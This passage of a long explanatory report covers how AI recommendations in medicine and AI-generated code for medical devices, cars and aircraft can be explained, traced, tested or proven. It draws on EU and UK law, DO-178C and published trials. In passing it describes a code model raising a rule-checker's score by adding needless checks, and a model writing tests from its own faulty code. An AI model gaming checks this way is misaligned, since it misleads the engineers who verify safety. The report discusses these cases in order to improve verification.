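The Commission can still reduce the duties. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where manufacturers may follow their sector's law instead of particular AI Act requirements, provided that law protects people at least as well. It may limit Articles 12, 13 and 14 in this way. Article 13 is a plausible candidate because the device rules already require detailed instructions. Those rules have no direct counterpart to Article 12's automatic logs or Article 14's provision on automation bias.

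For now, the manufacturer's main duties come from the Medical Devices Regulation, which requires it to manage risks, evaluate the device clinically, state the device's limitations and report serious incidents. Designers must also ensure the software's "repeatability, reliability and performance" for its intended use, which is difficult for a model that can recommend different drugs for the same case. The regulation doesn't expressly require anyone to explain an individual recommendation.

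### A refused phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to requiring a causal explanation. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, with tighter limits for health data. Under Article 15, people can ask an organisation for the data it holds about them. If it has made an automated decision covered by Article 22, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

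The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit too low. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough, because the customer couldn't easily understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result.

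This suggestion is in effect a perturbation test. An explanation such as "With €300 more income a month, you would have passed" shows the customer what affected the decision. A list of sensible reasons for refusing credit would not show this, because the company might not have applied them. The words "actually applied" therefore seem to require a faithful explanation, whereas the AI Act and the American rules mostly call for information that helps someone use or review an output.

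For a language model, a comparable explanation would give how often the recommendation changed when the prompt included the allergy letter. A hospital could produce this for a closed model if the same version were still available. Stating the principles the model applied would be harder, because a model whose answers vary from run to run may not apply any fixed principle.

The Court also ruled that a company that says an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. This helps a patient only if the organisation that made the decision has the information, and a hospital that rents access to a closed model does not have the model's weights or training data.

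### When a doctor makes the final decision

Most medical recommendations fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR because a doctor makes the decision. Ankolekar calls this a paradox, since the human review that should protect patients may weaken their claim to an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act was meant to fill gaps of this kind, and it also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. The research programme AlgoSoc explains that it matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. But neither right applies to most medical devices.

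A patient might get around this with an earlier ruling. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that a German agency's credit score could be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender made the final choice. If a hospital's doctors approved nearly every recommendation within seconds, a patient could argue that the assistant was in effect making the decisions. She could use the hospital's log to show how long the reviews took and how often doctors changed the drug.

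The hospital could reply that a doctor examines the patient, knows things the software doesn't and has a professional duty to judge for herself. In the amoxicillin case, the doctor also shortened the course, which suggests that she considered the advice. Neither credit ruling settles the question for medicine, but a court would probably accept her involvement as human review, even though she missed the allergy.

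The patient's ordinary right to her data doesn't depend on any of this. She can ask for a copy of the personal data that the hospital holds, which should include the patient details sent to the assistant and the recommendation about her, if the hospital kept them. These records don't explain the recommendation, but they might be more useful to her than a long explanation if, for example, they show that the allergy field was empty.

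The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of Britain's version of the GDPR. Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. A patient could therefore question how carefully the doctor reviewed the recommendation. British courts may take the Austrian ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

### The AI Airlock

The AI Act doesn't apply in Great Britain, where the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software under separate device rules. Its AI Airlock programme works with the makers of real products to study regulatory problems. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* describes the programme's online workshop on explanation, held on 18 March 2025. The participants came from industry, clinical practice, universities and public bodies, including the National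 Health Service and NICE, which issues treatment guidelines. The MHRA doesn't say how many people took part, and it presents their views as workshop findings, not as formal policy.

The workshop's participants discussed OncoFlow, a system that suggests cancer treatments. One model extracts information from patient records and another matches it to treatments, using a combination of language models and rules. Its sources include NICE guidelines, clinical trials and lists of approved drugs. The participants considered three ways to explain OncoFlow. The workshop shows what people wanted, but they didn't measure whether any of the three helped clinicians catch errors.

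A written explainability statement describes in plain language how the system as a whole reaches its recommendations. Participants wanted the MHRA to provide or endorse a standard template, with different detail for patients, clinicians and regulators. Such a statement could list the patient's record and NICE guidelines as OncoFlow's inputs, but could not explain why OncoFlow suggested a particular drug.

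The next approach was a flowchart showing the steps from the patient's information to the recommendation. Participants found this useful for routine and complex cases, especially if busy clinicians could start with a short summary and open further detail. They agreed that it must show which data sources were missing. They also worried that a system using only the patient's record would miss the patient's preferences and home life. The MHRA calls the flowchart a way of "showing how the AI thinks", which is true only if each box represents a step the software carried out. A flowchart of fixed rules can meet that condition, but one based on a language model's written reasoning may not.

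The last approach used Shapley values, the attribution scores described earlier, to show how changes in the wording of a clinical report affected the information the system extracted. One concern was that clinicians might not trust the scores, because factors that matter statistically may not match clinical reasoning. Participants suggested comparing several methods and checking whether the results agreed with clinicians' experience. These checks could expose some faults, but they could also favour the wrong explanation. If a model relied on the order of a list, a score that faithfully showed this would look strange to a clinician, who might therefore reject it.

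The workshop recommended that the MHRA consider separate explanation criteria for each group of users. Participants also wanted makers to test explanations with the people who would use them, and to design products for users with little knowledge of AI. They disagreed about whether the need for explanation depends on having a human reviewer. Some warned against using one AI model to check another, since nobody would know which was right if the two disagreed. The MHRA says the findings will inform Britain's National AI Commission, which is to help shape the rules for AI in healthcare.

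### A patient asks why

Suppose the woman with pneumonia took the amoxicillin at a hospital in the EU, survived a severe allergic reaction, and now asks why she was given the drug. National law on patients' rights requires her doctor to answer, as with any treatment. The hospital will need help from the assistant's manufacturer, which depends on the company that provides the language model.

| Who | What it should supply | What it may lack |
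|---|---|---|
| Hospital | The assistant's role, the facts it received, the doctor's reasons, the alternatives and a copy of the patient's data | The provider's hidden instructions and any reliable account of the model's computation |
| Manufacturer | The software version, the search rules, known limitations and the results of its investigation | The model's training data and a full history of changes to the model |
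| Model provider | Documentation of the model's capabilities and limits, the exact version and technical help | The patient's prompt, if the hospital asked it not to keep prompts, and the random draws |

The manufacturer has to investigate a serious incident under the device rules. The model provider must already give documentation of the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it. From August 2028, the amended Article 25 will also require a written agreement between the two companies for products that the high-risk rules cover. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and assistance that the manufacturer needs to comply with the Act, which could include notice of updates and help with test runs. Breaches of this duty will be punishable by fines. Today the manufacturer can insist on such terms only if it has enough bargaining power.

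With a good log, the hospital could tell her: "The assistant suggested amoxicillin because it is a usual first choice for mild pneumonia. Your allergy list was empty. We had a letter about your reaction to penicillin, but the search ranked it ninth and the assistant received only the top five documents. Your doctor shortened the course and approved the drug without seeing the letter."

The first sentence of that reply presents a justification as the cause. The hospital could instead say: "The assistant suggested amoxicillin, which is a usual first choice for mild pneumonia. When we repeated the case 100 times with the letter included, it suggested doxycycline 98 times." This would tell the patient which failure put her at risk and show the hospital what to fix.

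None of the three organisations may be able to say why the model chose amoxicillin over doxycycline in that run. This patient probably does not need that answer, because the missing letter explains why the hospital gave her a dangerous drug. If the letter had been in the prompt and the model had still recommended amoxicillin, she would want to know why the letter had made no difference, and she might never find out.

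## What must be traceable when generated code goes into safety-critical products?

Engineers who use a model to write software for a medical device have an easier task than a hospital that has to explain a model's recommendation, because the device contains the finished code, not the model. They can examine the code before any patient depends on it, and the code doesn't change when the provider updates the model.

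The duties for generated code come from the product it goes into, because code generation is not itself a regulated industry. The main software standards are DO-178C for aircraft, ISO 26262 for cars and IEC 62304 for medical devices. They generally take effect through regulators or customers. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts DO-178C as one way to meet its rules, according to its *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). All three require traceability, and which links they require depends partly on how much harm a failure could do.

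| Standard | Levels of risk | What developers must link |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | A (a failure could be catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety) | Levels A to C: system requirements, high-level and low-level software requirements, code and tests. Level D: system requirements, high-level requirements and their tests |
| ISO 26262 | ASIL A to D, with D the highest | At every ASIL: each safety requirement to its source, to the design or lower-level requirement that carries it out, and to its verification |
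| IEC 62304 | A (no unacceptable risk) to C (possible death or serious injury) | Every class: system requirements, software requirements, system tests and risk controls in the software. Classes B and C: also each hazard to its possible software cause, the risk control and the evidence that it works |

Links between requirements, code and tests have to work in both directions, so that reviewers can find requirements that lack code or tests, and code that no requirement calls for. Under DO-178C, code with no requirement behind it is a certification finding even if it works correctly, as *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out.

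*ReqToCode* (2026) argues that generated code must be as explainable, reviewable and traceable as handwritten code. That standard is demanding, but it has never required an account of the programmer's thought process.

### A pump that runs for a second too long

Suppose an infusion pump, which pushes a drug through a tube into a patient's vein, must stop within 2 seconds of a blockage. An engineer asks a model for the function that handles blockages, and it writes:

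```
if (blocked()) {
    for (int i = 0; i < 3; i++) {
        wait_ms(1000);
        if (!blocked()) return;
    }
    stop_pump();
}
```

When the sensor first shows a blockage, the function reads it three more times, waiting one second before each reading. It stops the pump only if every reading shows a blockage, so the pump may run for 3 seconds after the first one.

The retries are reasonable because a patient who bends an arm can briefly raise the pressure, and a pump that stopped each time would interrupt treatment and train nurses to ignore its alarms. But the engineers never decided how much delay to accept in return for fewer false alarms. The code sets that tradeoff implicitly, and it passes any test that checks only whether the pump stops. Linking each part of the code to a requirement and a test exposes the problem.

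| Part of the code | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Read the sensor | Stop within 2 seconds of a blockage | Block the tube and time the stop |
| Wait and read again, three times | None | None |
| Stop the pump | Stop within 2 seconds of a blockage | Block the tube and time the stop |

A reviewer can see the gap in the second row before anyone runs the pump. The timed test then fails. The full delay is even longer than 3 seconds, because the software doesn't read the sensor continuously and the motor takes time to stop:

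longest delay = p + n × d + m

Here p is the longest gap between routine sensor readings, n is the number of retries, d is the time between retries, and m is the time the motor needs. If p is 0.5 seconds and m is 0.1, the generated code can take 3.6 seconds. With retries 0.2 seconds apart, the longest delay would be 1.2 seconds, which meets the requirement.

Changing the interval would fix the timing but leave the retries without a requirement. The team would have to add one, such as "Confirm a blockage with three more readings, 0.2 seconds apart", and assess its effect on safety. Adding this requirement, which DO-178C calls a derived requirement, would make the retries an explicit decision that someone has made and can defend.

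The team can reject the original code without knowing why the model generated it, because 3 seconds is too long whatever the cause. The model may have reproduced a pattern from network software, where retries are common, or it may have been influenced by a comment in the file about a noisy sensor. Knowing the cause would help the team prevent the same fault in other functions. Attribution methods such as Code Gradients estimate whether a requirement influenced the code, but a safety assessor has to know whether the code meets the requirement.

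The links must be detailed enough to expose the retries. *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* (2026) cites a survey which found that most traceability tools link requirements to whole modules or tests, not to lines of code. Such a tool would link the entire function to the 2-second requirement and report no gap. Asking the model to cite a requirement for each line is more precise, but the model could cite the 2-second requirement for the retry loop too, so someone still has to check that each link is correct.

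### Qualifying the tool or verifying its output

Developers qualify a software tool to show that they can trust it enough to omit or reduce checks on its output. DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, has five tool qualification levels, and TQL-1 is the strictest. The FAA specifies which level applies to each kind of tool and software.

| What the tool does | Level A software | Level B | Level C | Level D |
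|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks software, and its results justify reducing other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checks software without replacing other work | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

To qualify a code generator at TQL-1, a developer has to specify what it should do, show that it does so, and supply records of how its makers built it. A language model is hard to qualify this way because it accepts almost any text, may write different code for the same request, and contains billions of weights that nobody set to meet a requirement. The provider of a closed model would also have to share its development records.

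The FAA expects developers to analyse the impact of changes to a previously qualified tool. This adds to the difficulty because providers often replace their models and sometimes change them without notice.

The alternative is to leave the model unqualified and verify everything it writes. AFuzion's *DO-330 Introduction* lists three questions that decide whether a tool needs qualification. The first is whether the tool could insert an error or miss one, and a language model plainly could. The second is whether its output will go unverified, which developers can prevent. Pothon writes in a booklet on tool qualification that a tool needs no qualification under DO-178C if reviews, analyses or other tools fully verify its output. Developers already treat most compilers, which turn source code into machine code, this way.

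ISO 26262 similarly bases tool qualification on whether a tool's fault could violate a safety requirement and how likely the developers are to detect it. If detection is very likely, the tool needs no qualification. IEC 62304 has no comparable scale.

This approach saves only the work of writing the code. The team still has to do all the verification, which often costs more than writing the code when the software is high-risk. If the team has a second model review the code and skips its own review, it is using that model as a checking tool, which would itself need qualification.

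### What authorities have said

Public authorities have so far said more about AI inside products than about AI that writes the products' code. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency was moving towards AI requirements for particular domains. The FDA's August discussion paper likewise concerns devices that contain generative AI. Neither settles what evidence a manufacturer needs for a function that a model wrote.

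In a 2024 roadmap on AI safety, the FAA recommends using existing aviation requirements, treating AI as a tool rather than a human, and assigning responsibility clearly. For the pump, that would mean a named engineer, not the model, is responsible for the retry loop. The US Department of Defense (DoD) calls traceability and compliance essential when generated code enters its software.

NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* recommends keeping AI out of safety-critical applications unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The guidance mainly covers AI that runs inside a system. An older NASA rule for code generators of any kind requires projects to verify both the generator and its code, and to control the generator's input, output and any manual changes.

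A team that uses a language model should log its prompts and model versions so that it can investigate faults, but the log can't replace the code as the official record. Engineers using a conventional generator can edit a diagram and generate the program again, but a language model's output varies, so the team has to store and verify the exact code that goes into the product.

### Tests, static analysis and proof

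Testing the pump shows only how it behaves in the cases tested. Static analysis examines code without running it, so even before the pump is built, an analyser could add up the waits in the code and report a delay of at least 3 seconds.

A formal proof can cover every case. The engineer first states the requirement mathematically. The pump has 2 seconds in total, and the motor and the gap between readings may use 0.6 of them. The code must therefore give the stop command within 1.4 seconds of the first blocked reading, for every sequence of readings in which the blockage persists. A program then tries to prove this from the code. Here the proof would fail, and some tools would also report four blocked readings in a row as a sequence that breaks the rule.

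A proof still depends on its assumptions, for example that the sensor works and that `wait_ms(1000)` lasts one second. Engineers can test these on the real pump. The proving software can also have faults, so it may need qualification if it replaces other checks. A NASA-funded study simulated qualification for two such tools, Java PathFinder and CodeHawk.

### NASA's proofs for generated flight code

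NASA faced a similar problem well before language models. Its engineers drew control systems as diagrams, and a commercial program called Real-Time Workshop turned the diagrams into C code. Denney and Fischer explain in *Generating Code Review Documentation for Auto-Generated Mission-Critical Software* that such generators were rarely qualified. Testing one could require detailed knowledge of its proprietary workings, and developers had to repeat qualification for every project and every version.

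The tool AutoCert treats the generator as a black box and checks each program the generator produces. Engineers supply assumptions about the program's inputs and requirements for its outputs. AutoCert looks for familiar patterns in the code and uses them to add statements about what should be true at particular lines. It then turns these statements into mathematical claims, which a theorem prover tries to prove. A wrong guess should make a proof fail, so nobody has to trust the guesses.

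Denney and Fischer's *A Verification-Driven Approach to Traceability and Documentation for Auto-Generated Mathematical Software* gives an example from spacecraft navigation software. The Mach number is the vehicle's speed divided by the speed of sound at its altitude. The generated code spreads this simple calculation over almost 400 lines and stores the speed in a variable called `sin_theta`, a name left over from another calculation. A tool that linked code to requirements by matching names could easily make a mistake here. AutoCert identifies the calculation from what the code does and proves that the link to the requirement is correct.

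AutoCert then writes a report explaining how the code meets each requirement, with links to the relevant lines and proofs. Denney and Fischer argue that certification needs this explanation because a verdict alone would only replace trust in the generator with trust in the checker. The explanation justifies the code but doesn't show why Real-Time Workshop arranged it as it did, which reviewers don't need to know.

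The precedent supports checking each program when nobody can qualify the generator. But AutoCert relies on conventional generators reusing the same patterns. Language models write more varied code, so the pattern-matching step would probably need to change, although the proofs would work the same way.

### Trials in cars and aircraft

In *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software*, Nouri, Andersson and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write a function that changes lanes when braking can't prevent a collision. They started the process 20 times and asked for one correction each time, which gave 40 versions. The 26th version was the first to pass all seven simulated traffic tests. Six of the corrections made the code worse, because the program then failed to run in at least some tests.

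GPT-4 is now an old model, and current ones would probably need fewer attempts. But a better model won't fix a weakness in the method. The researchers described the test scenarios and results in the correction prompts, and they used the same seven tests to pick the best version. That version may perform better on those tests than on the road, so it needs to be tested in new scenarios before anyone relies on it.

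In a related trial, *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) left the test descriptions out of the prompts for this reason. The trial also shows why engineers should check how a program meets its goal. Asked for code that would brake above a certain speed, one small model twice wrote code that reversed the car's speed instead. The researchers counted these programs as failures because the requirement was to brake. Kirchner and Knoll (2025), in *Generating Automotive Code*, told the model that a unit test had failed but withheld the details, so that it couldn't fit its code to individual tests.

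In the most recent trial, reported in *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for AUMOVIO, a car-parts company, and tested it on the company's production code. Comments in that code already cited requirement numbers, so the assistant could look up the full text of each requirement and put it in the prompt. The researchers tested several models on 822 functions and counted violations of coding rules based on industry standards.

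| Average violations of coding rules per function | C | C++ |
|---|---|---|
| Best generated code | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| AUMOVIO engineers' code | 2.45 | 0.84 |

Zinovyeva and colleagues warn that the generated C code is not necessarily better than the code engineers had written for production vehicles, even though it scored twice as well. Their checker looks for patterns, such as a check that a value exists before the function uses it. Engineers often omit this check when another part of the program has already made it, but the checker analyzes one function at a time and counts the omission as a violation. A model can improve its score by adding checks everywhere, which takes up memory and complicates the program's timing without necessarily making it safer. The researchers did not test whether the code compiled, worked or met the requirements in its prompt.

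Nine AUMOVIO developers then used the assistant for two weeks. They could run the checker on any code, including their own, instead of relying on the model to run it. The researchers call the checker the most-used tool, but it received four votes against three each for the tools that wrote and edited code, too small a difference to mean much. Only one developer said the generated code always followed the rules.

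Other trials have produced proofs. In *Toward Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, Tahat, Hardin and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex agents at the aerospace company Collins. On a benchmark based on an infant incubator, the agents wrote code, ran a prover and fixed what failed. Agents given rules curated by experts fully proved the application logic in 25 minutes, while agents without those rules had not produced provable code after 33 minutes.

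The agents also translated the written requirements into the formal statements that the prover used. The proof therefore shows that the code matches the agents' translation, and an engineer has to check that translation against the requirements. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) describes a safer division of work, in which the engineer writes the specification and tools verify the model's code against it. The paper presents the result as evidence towards a safety case, not as certification, which also requires checks on the requirements and the development process.

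*AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs* (Petrovic, 2026) describes a tool chain that automates still more of the process, generating designs, simulations and tests as well as code. The researchers tried it on a vehicle test bench. Engineers can use the intermediate documents as checkpoints, but these are useful only if engineers have time to read them.

### What complete links can miss

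Every link can be correct even when the requirement is wrong. If someone had typed 20 seconds instead of 2, the pump's retries would meet the requirement, the timed test would pass and a prover would confirm that the code meets the requirement. Doctors, nurses and safety engineers have to catch this error by asking what a patient can tolerate.

A requirement may also be missing. Pressure builds up behind a blockage in the tube, and when a nurse clears it, the trapped drug can surge into the patient. A pump could stop in 1 second and still cause this overdose if nobody had specified that it must relieve the pressure before the blockage is cleared. Tracing backwards finds code that doesn't correspond to any requirement, but it can't show that a requirement is missing. To find missing requirements, the team needs a separate study of what could go wrong, along with reports of accidents involving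 similar pumps.

Tests are weak evidence if the same model writes them from its own code. After writing three one-second retries, a model might write a test that simulates a blockage, moves the clock forward 3 seconds and confirms that the pump has stopped. The test would pass, and someone could link it to the 2-second requirement. Zinovyeva and colleagues warn that a generator and a checker from the same family of models can miss the same defect. It is better for a different person or model to write the test from the requirement, without seeing the code. DO-178C requires independent checks for many of its objectives at the highest levels. Two models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes, so a person should review the most important tests.

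Reviewers also have limited time. If an engineer can carefully check 200 lines an hour and an agent writes 10,000 lines overnight, one night's output takes 50 hours to review. Thomas and Wagner (2026) warn in *Culture Clashes* that engineers may rely on these tools too much or reject useful output without good reason. A growing backlog makes over-reliance more tempting, because approving a traceability link takes seconds and checking it may take an hour.

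The pump's makers could generate only as much code as they can review. They could also use proofs to check properties such as timing, which would leave reviewers more time to look for wrong and missing requirements.

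## Can testing and clinical trials take the place of explanation?

The infusion pump's engineers can accept or reject a function without knowing why a model wrote it, because they can test the code and sometimes prove that it meets its requirements. Some doctors and philosophers want hospitals to judge medical AI similarly, by measuring how well it works instead of asking how it reached each answer. Others think hospitals should avoid models that nobody understands, or that hospitals owe patients reasons no matter how accurate a system is.

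### Understandable models, trials or reasons

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build models people can understand instead of building opaque models and explaining them separately. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly could replace the model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and a doctor can't tell whether her patient is one of them. Even an explanation that predicts every output correctly may rely on different facts than the model does.

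This is a strong argument against explanations that imitate a whole model, but a weaker one against a limited causal claim, such as "With the allergy letter in the prompt, the assistant recommends doxycycline in 98 runs out of 100." That claim leaves out almost everything about the model, but it can still be true, and the hospital can use it to identify what to repair.

Rudin also disputes the common belief that understandable models are less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use, predicts from more than 130 factors whether someone will be arrested again. Three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences did about as well on data from one Florida county. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will have at least one error. Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes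 decisions whenever an understandable model performs equally well. A milder rule would make sellers report how accurate the understandable alternatives are.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already depends on treatments nobody fully understands. In *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, Ratti and Zuchowski explain the parallel: doctors often can't say how a drug works, but trials can still reliably show that it works. London wants hospitals to limit each AI system to tasks for which studies have shown it to be accurate. If they choose a less accurate system because it is easier to understand, some patients will go undiagnosed. In *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), Babic and colleagues likewise prefer well-designed clinical trials to explanations of opaque models in high-stakes medicine.

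A convincing mechanism can also be wrong. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* cites drugs that doctors gave to heart attack patients to prevent dangerous heart rhythms. The treatment made sense in theory but increased deaths from those rhythms.

According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) accept that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour. But they doubt that explanations help with a single patient, because the reader often can't tell whether the explanation is sensible and falls back on intuition. In a 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi cited an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when they could see a model's formula than when they couldn't.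 That result is also awkward for Rudin, since the formula was the model and not an approximation of it. Ghassemi would rather tell doctors when a model is likely to be wrong, and keep explanations for audits.

*The Right to Explanation*, a work of moral philosophy, argues that people need explanations to plan their lives under an institution's rules and to correct its mistakes, at least when they can't realistically avoid the institution. In Washington, D.C., for example, the city used a complex, proprietary model's ratings in deciding which teachers to fire, and the teachers couldn't find anyone to explain the results. A low error rate doesn't remove the need for explanation, because someone who suffers one of the few errors still has to show that it is an error. Herrera makes a similar argument about language models, saying that explanations let people contest decisions as well as understand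 them.

The proposed right is fairly limited. It covers explanations based on the institution's rules and causal explanations of how decisions work across a population, but doesn't seem to require a full account of what produced one output. Even so, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* that people usually have no such right. MINT's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)* summarises their objection that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. For the pneumonia patient, a second doctor who checked for allergies might have been more useful than an explanation. But she couldn't have asked for one to correct a mistake she didn't know about.

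### Drugs that worked before anyone knew how

Doctors gave aspirin for pain for about seventy years before researchers discovered how it works, and nobody fully understands why lithium steadies mood. A drug trial compares a fixed substance, at set doses, with a placebo or another treatment in a defined group of patients. It can establish how much better the treated patients do on average without establishing why, but it gives much less information about people unlike those in the trial.

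| | Lithium | A language model that gives medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers test | One substance at known doses | One version of a model, with its instructions and search software |
| Intended use | Named conditions | Possibly anything a user asks |
| Same input again | The same substance | Possibly a different answer |
| After the test | The manufacturer keeps the composition constant | The provider may update the model, sometimes without notice |

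Ratti and Zuchowski conclude that developers can borrow the strategy of drug testing but cannot copy it exactly. A drug is reliable only under certain conditions, such as the right dose, timing and type of patient. The equivalent conditions for an AI system include its users, its equipment and the data it receives. For example, a model might learn to recognise COVID-19 from symptoms that become less common as the virus mutates. A hospital would have to know these conditions to judge whether a good result elsewhere applied to its own patients.

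Trials work well when the task is narrow. Ratti and Zuchowski describe one in which either two people or one person with an AI system read the mammograms of 80,033 women. Researchers didn't need to explain the system's individual outputs to find, in initial results, that cancer detection was similar in both groups and that staff in the AI group had much less work.

Medicine relies on knowledge of how drugs affect the body as well as on trials. No ethical trial would give amoxicillin to people with a life-threatening penicillin allergy. Doctors know to avoid it in these patients because the immune system can react to the structure that penicillins share. This knowledge lets them foresee a danger to patients whom no trial included. Nobody understands a language model well enough to predict its failures in this way.

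Cinà and colleagues argue that a hospital can demand both explanation and validation, so it doesn't have to choose between them. They add that medicine doesn't treat all its tools like drugs. For example, only trained specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because someone has to recognise when it is going wrong.

### What 3,000 cases without an error would show

Suppose the pneumonia assistant handles 3,000 independent cases without a serious error. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

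p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3/3000 = 1 in 1,000

The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but the test can't rule out a rate just below 1 in 1,000. At that rate, an assistant that gave a million recommendations a year would make about 1,000 serious errors. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, the maker would need about 300,000 cases without an error. One error among the 3,000 cases would have raised the bound from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630.

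The bound applies only to cases like those tested. Suppose 1% of the patients, or 30, had a penicillin allergy that appeared only in a letter from another hospital. If the assistant made no errors in those 30 cases, the upper bound on its error rate for such patients would be about 9.5%. An assistant that erred in one in twenty such cases would still have about a 21% chance of making no errors in 30.

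The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and that reviewers recognise every serious error. If the maker produced the 3,000 cases by rewording 300 originals ten times each, they might provide little more evidence than the 300 originals, which would raise the bound to about 1 in 100. If reviewers notice only half the serious errors, the bound doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. If the provider replaces the model, the maker needs a reason to think the old result still applies.

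Drug trials miss rare harms for the same reason, so regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval. Makers of AI systems can also test dangerous situations more often than they occur in practice, but only if they think of those situations first. For example, testing the assistant on 3,000 patients whose allergy appears only in a letter could put an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on its error rate for that group.

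### Do explanations reveal errors that tests miss?

Rudin describes an X-ray model that had learned to use the word "portable" on the images. The word refers to a type of X-ray machine that hospitals tend to use for patients who are too ill to move. The model could do well on more images from the same hospital by using this shortcut. An explanation could expose the shortcut, and Rudin accepts that even an explanation of an opaque model would have done so. In a test at a hospital that used the machines differently, the model's accuracy might fall, but the test wouldn't identify the word as the cause.

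Rich Caruana and colleagues reported a similar case in 2015. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than others because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, which improved their survival. Anyone who could read the model's rules could see the danger of using them to decide who needed intensive care.

London replies that the prediction was accurate for patients who received the usual care, and that hospitals should validate a model for the exact decision they will use it to make. That is right, but a trial that used the model for the wrong decision could have revealed the danger only by putting patients with asthma at risk. Cinà and colleagues make the related point that explanations could help developers discard implausible models before a trial begins.

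It is less clear that explanations find hidden errors in language models. When Claude replied in Russian to English prompts, for example, the fault was visible in the output, and studying the model's activations helped researchers trace the cause. Researchers could test this by planting faults in several models and giving them to two groups of auditors with the same time and budget. Both groups could run tests, but only one could also use explanation methods. If that group found more of the faults without raising many more false alarms, the result would show that explanations are useful in audits.

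Doctors at the bedside need a separate experiment, because they have minutes instead of weeks. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* recommends comparing people's performance with and without explanations while keeping the AI's predictions the same. Researchers should measure how often people detect errors, how long they take, and their workload. Few of the experiments with doctors and programmers described earlier met this standard.

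Cinà and colleagues expect explanations to help more with health records than with images. When an explanation highlights a high glucose level in a record, a doctor can at least judge whether that fact should matter, but a heat map that highlights a kidney doesn't show whether the model recognised it as a kidney. Explanations may also help more with language models than with images, because prompts contain readable facts too.

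### Can tests cover open-ended use?

A maker can list the situations in which a pneumonia assistant might fail, but a general chatbot may receive a question nobody anticipated. Even for a narrow task, twenty facts about a patient, each present or absent, give more than a million combinations. Supporters of validation can reply that doctors are not tested on every combination either. Medical schools test a sample and assume the skill carries over to other cases, and the FDA's proposal to assess the competency of generative products rests on a similar idea.

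That assumption is safer to make about people, because examiners know roughly how the parts of a person's knowledge relate to each other. A language model can answer a hard question about dialysis and then fail an easy one when the wording changes. The editorial on human-centric healthcare therefore asks developers of generative systems to test explicitly whether sources support the answers and whether the answers stay consistent across inputs.

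A forecast would be a good way to test the assumption that test results hold for cases outside the test. Before release, a maker could publish the serious error rate it expected for each kind of request, including an "other" category for requests that fit nowhere else. Independent doctors could then grade a random sample of real answers without knowing the forecast. If forecasts held up for several products and after several updates, there would be good reason to trust tests beyond the cases they included. If errors clustered in the "other" category, makers would have good reason to block such requests.

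Explanation doesn't solve this problem by itself. Even a perfect explanation of why the assistant recommended amoxicillin for one patient may be little help in predicting what it will recommend for the next. An explanation helps with untested cases only if it identifies a general pattern, such as a tendency to ignore old letters.

### Is a checkable justification enough?

In *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025) argue that these explanations can be useful even though they may not replicate a model's reasoning. According to the abstract of the journal version, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, approximate explanations can help users understand how a system behaves, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify decisions they make with AI.

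The last of these benefits needs the least faithfulness. If the assistant cites a guideline and the patient's kidney function, the doctor can check both and defend the prescription, whatever caused the model to suggest it. Understanding how the system behaves requires more faithfulness, because a doctor who wrongly believes that the assistant always considers old letters may stop reading them herself.

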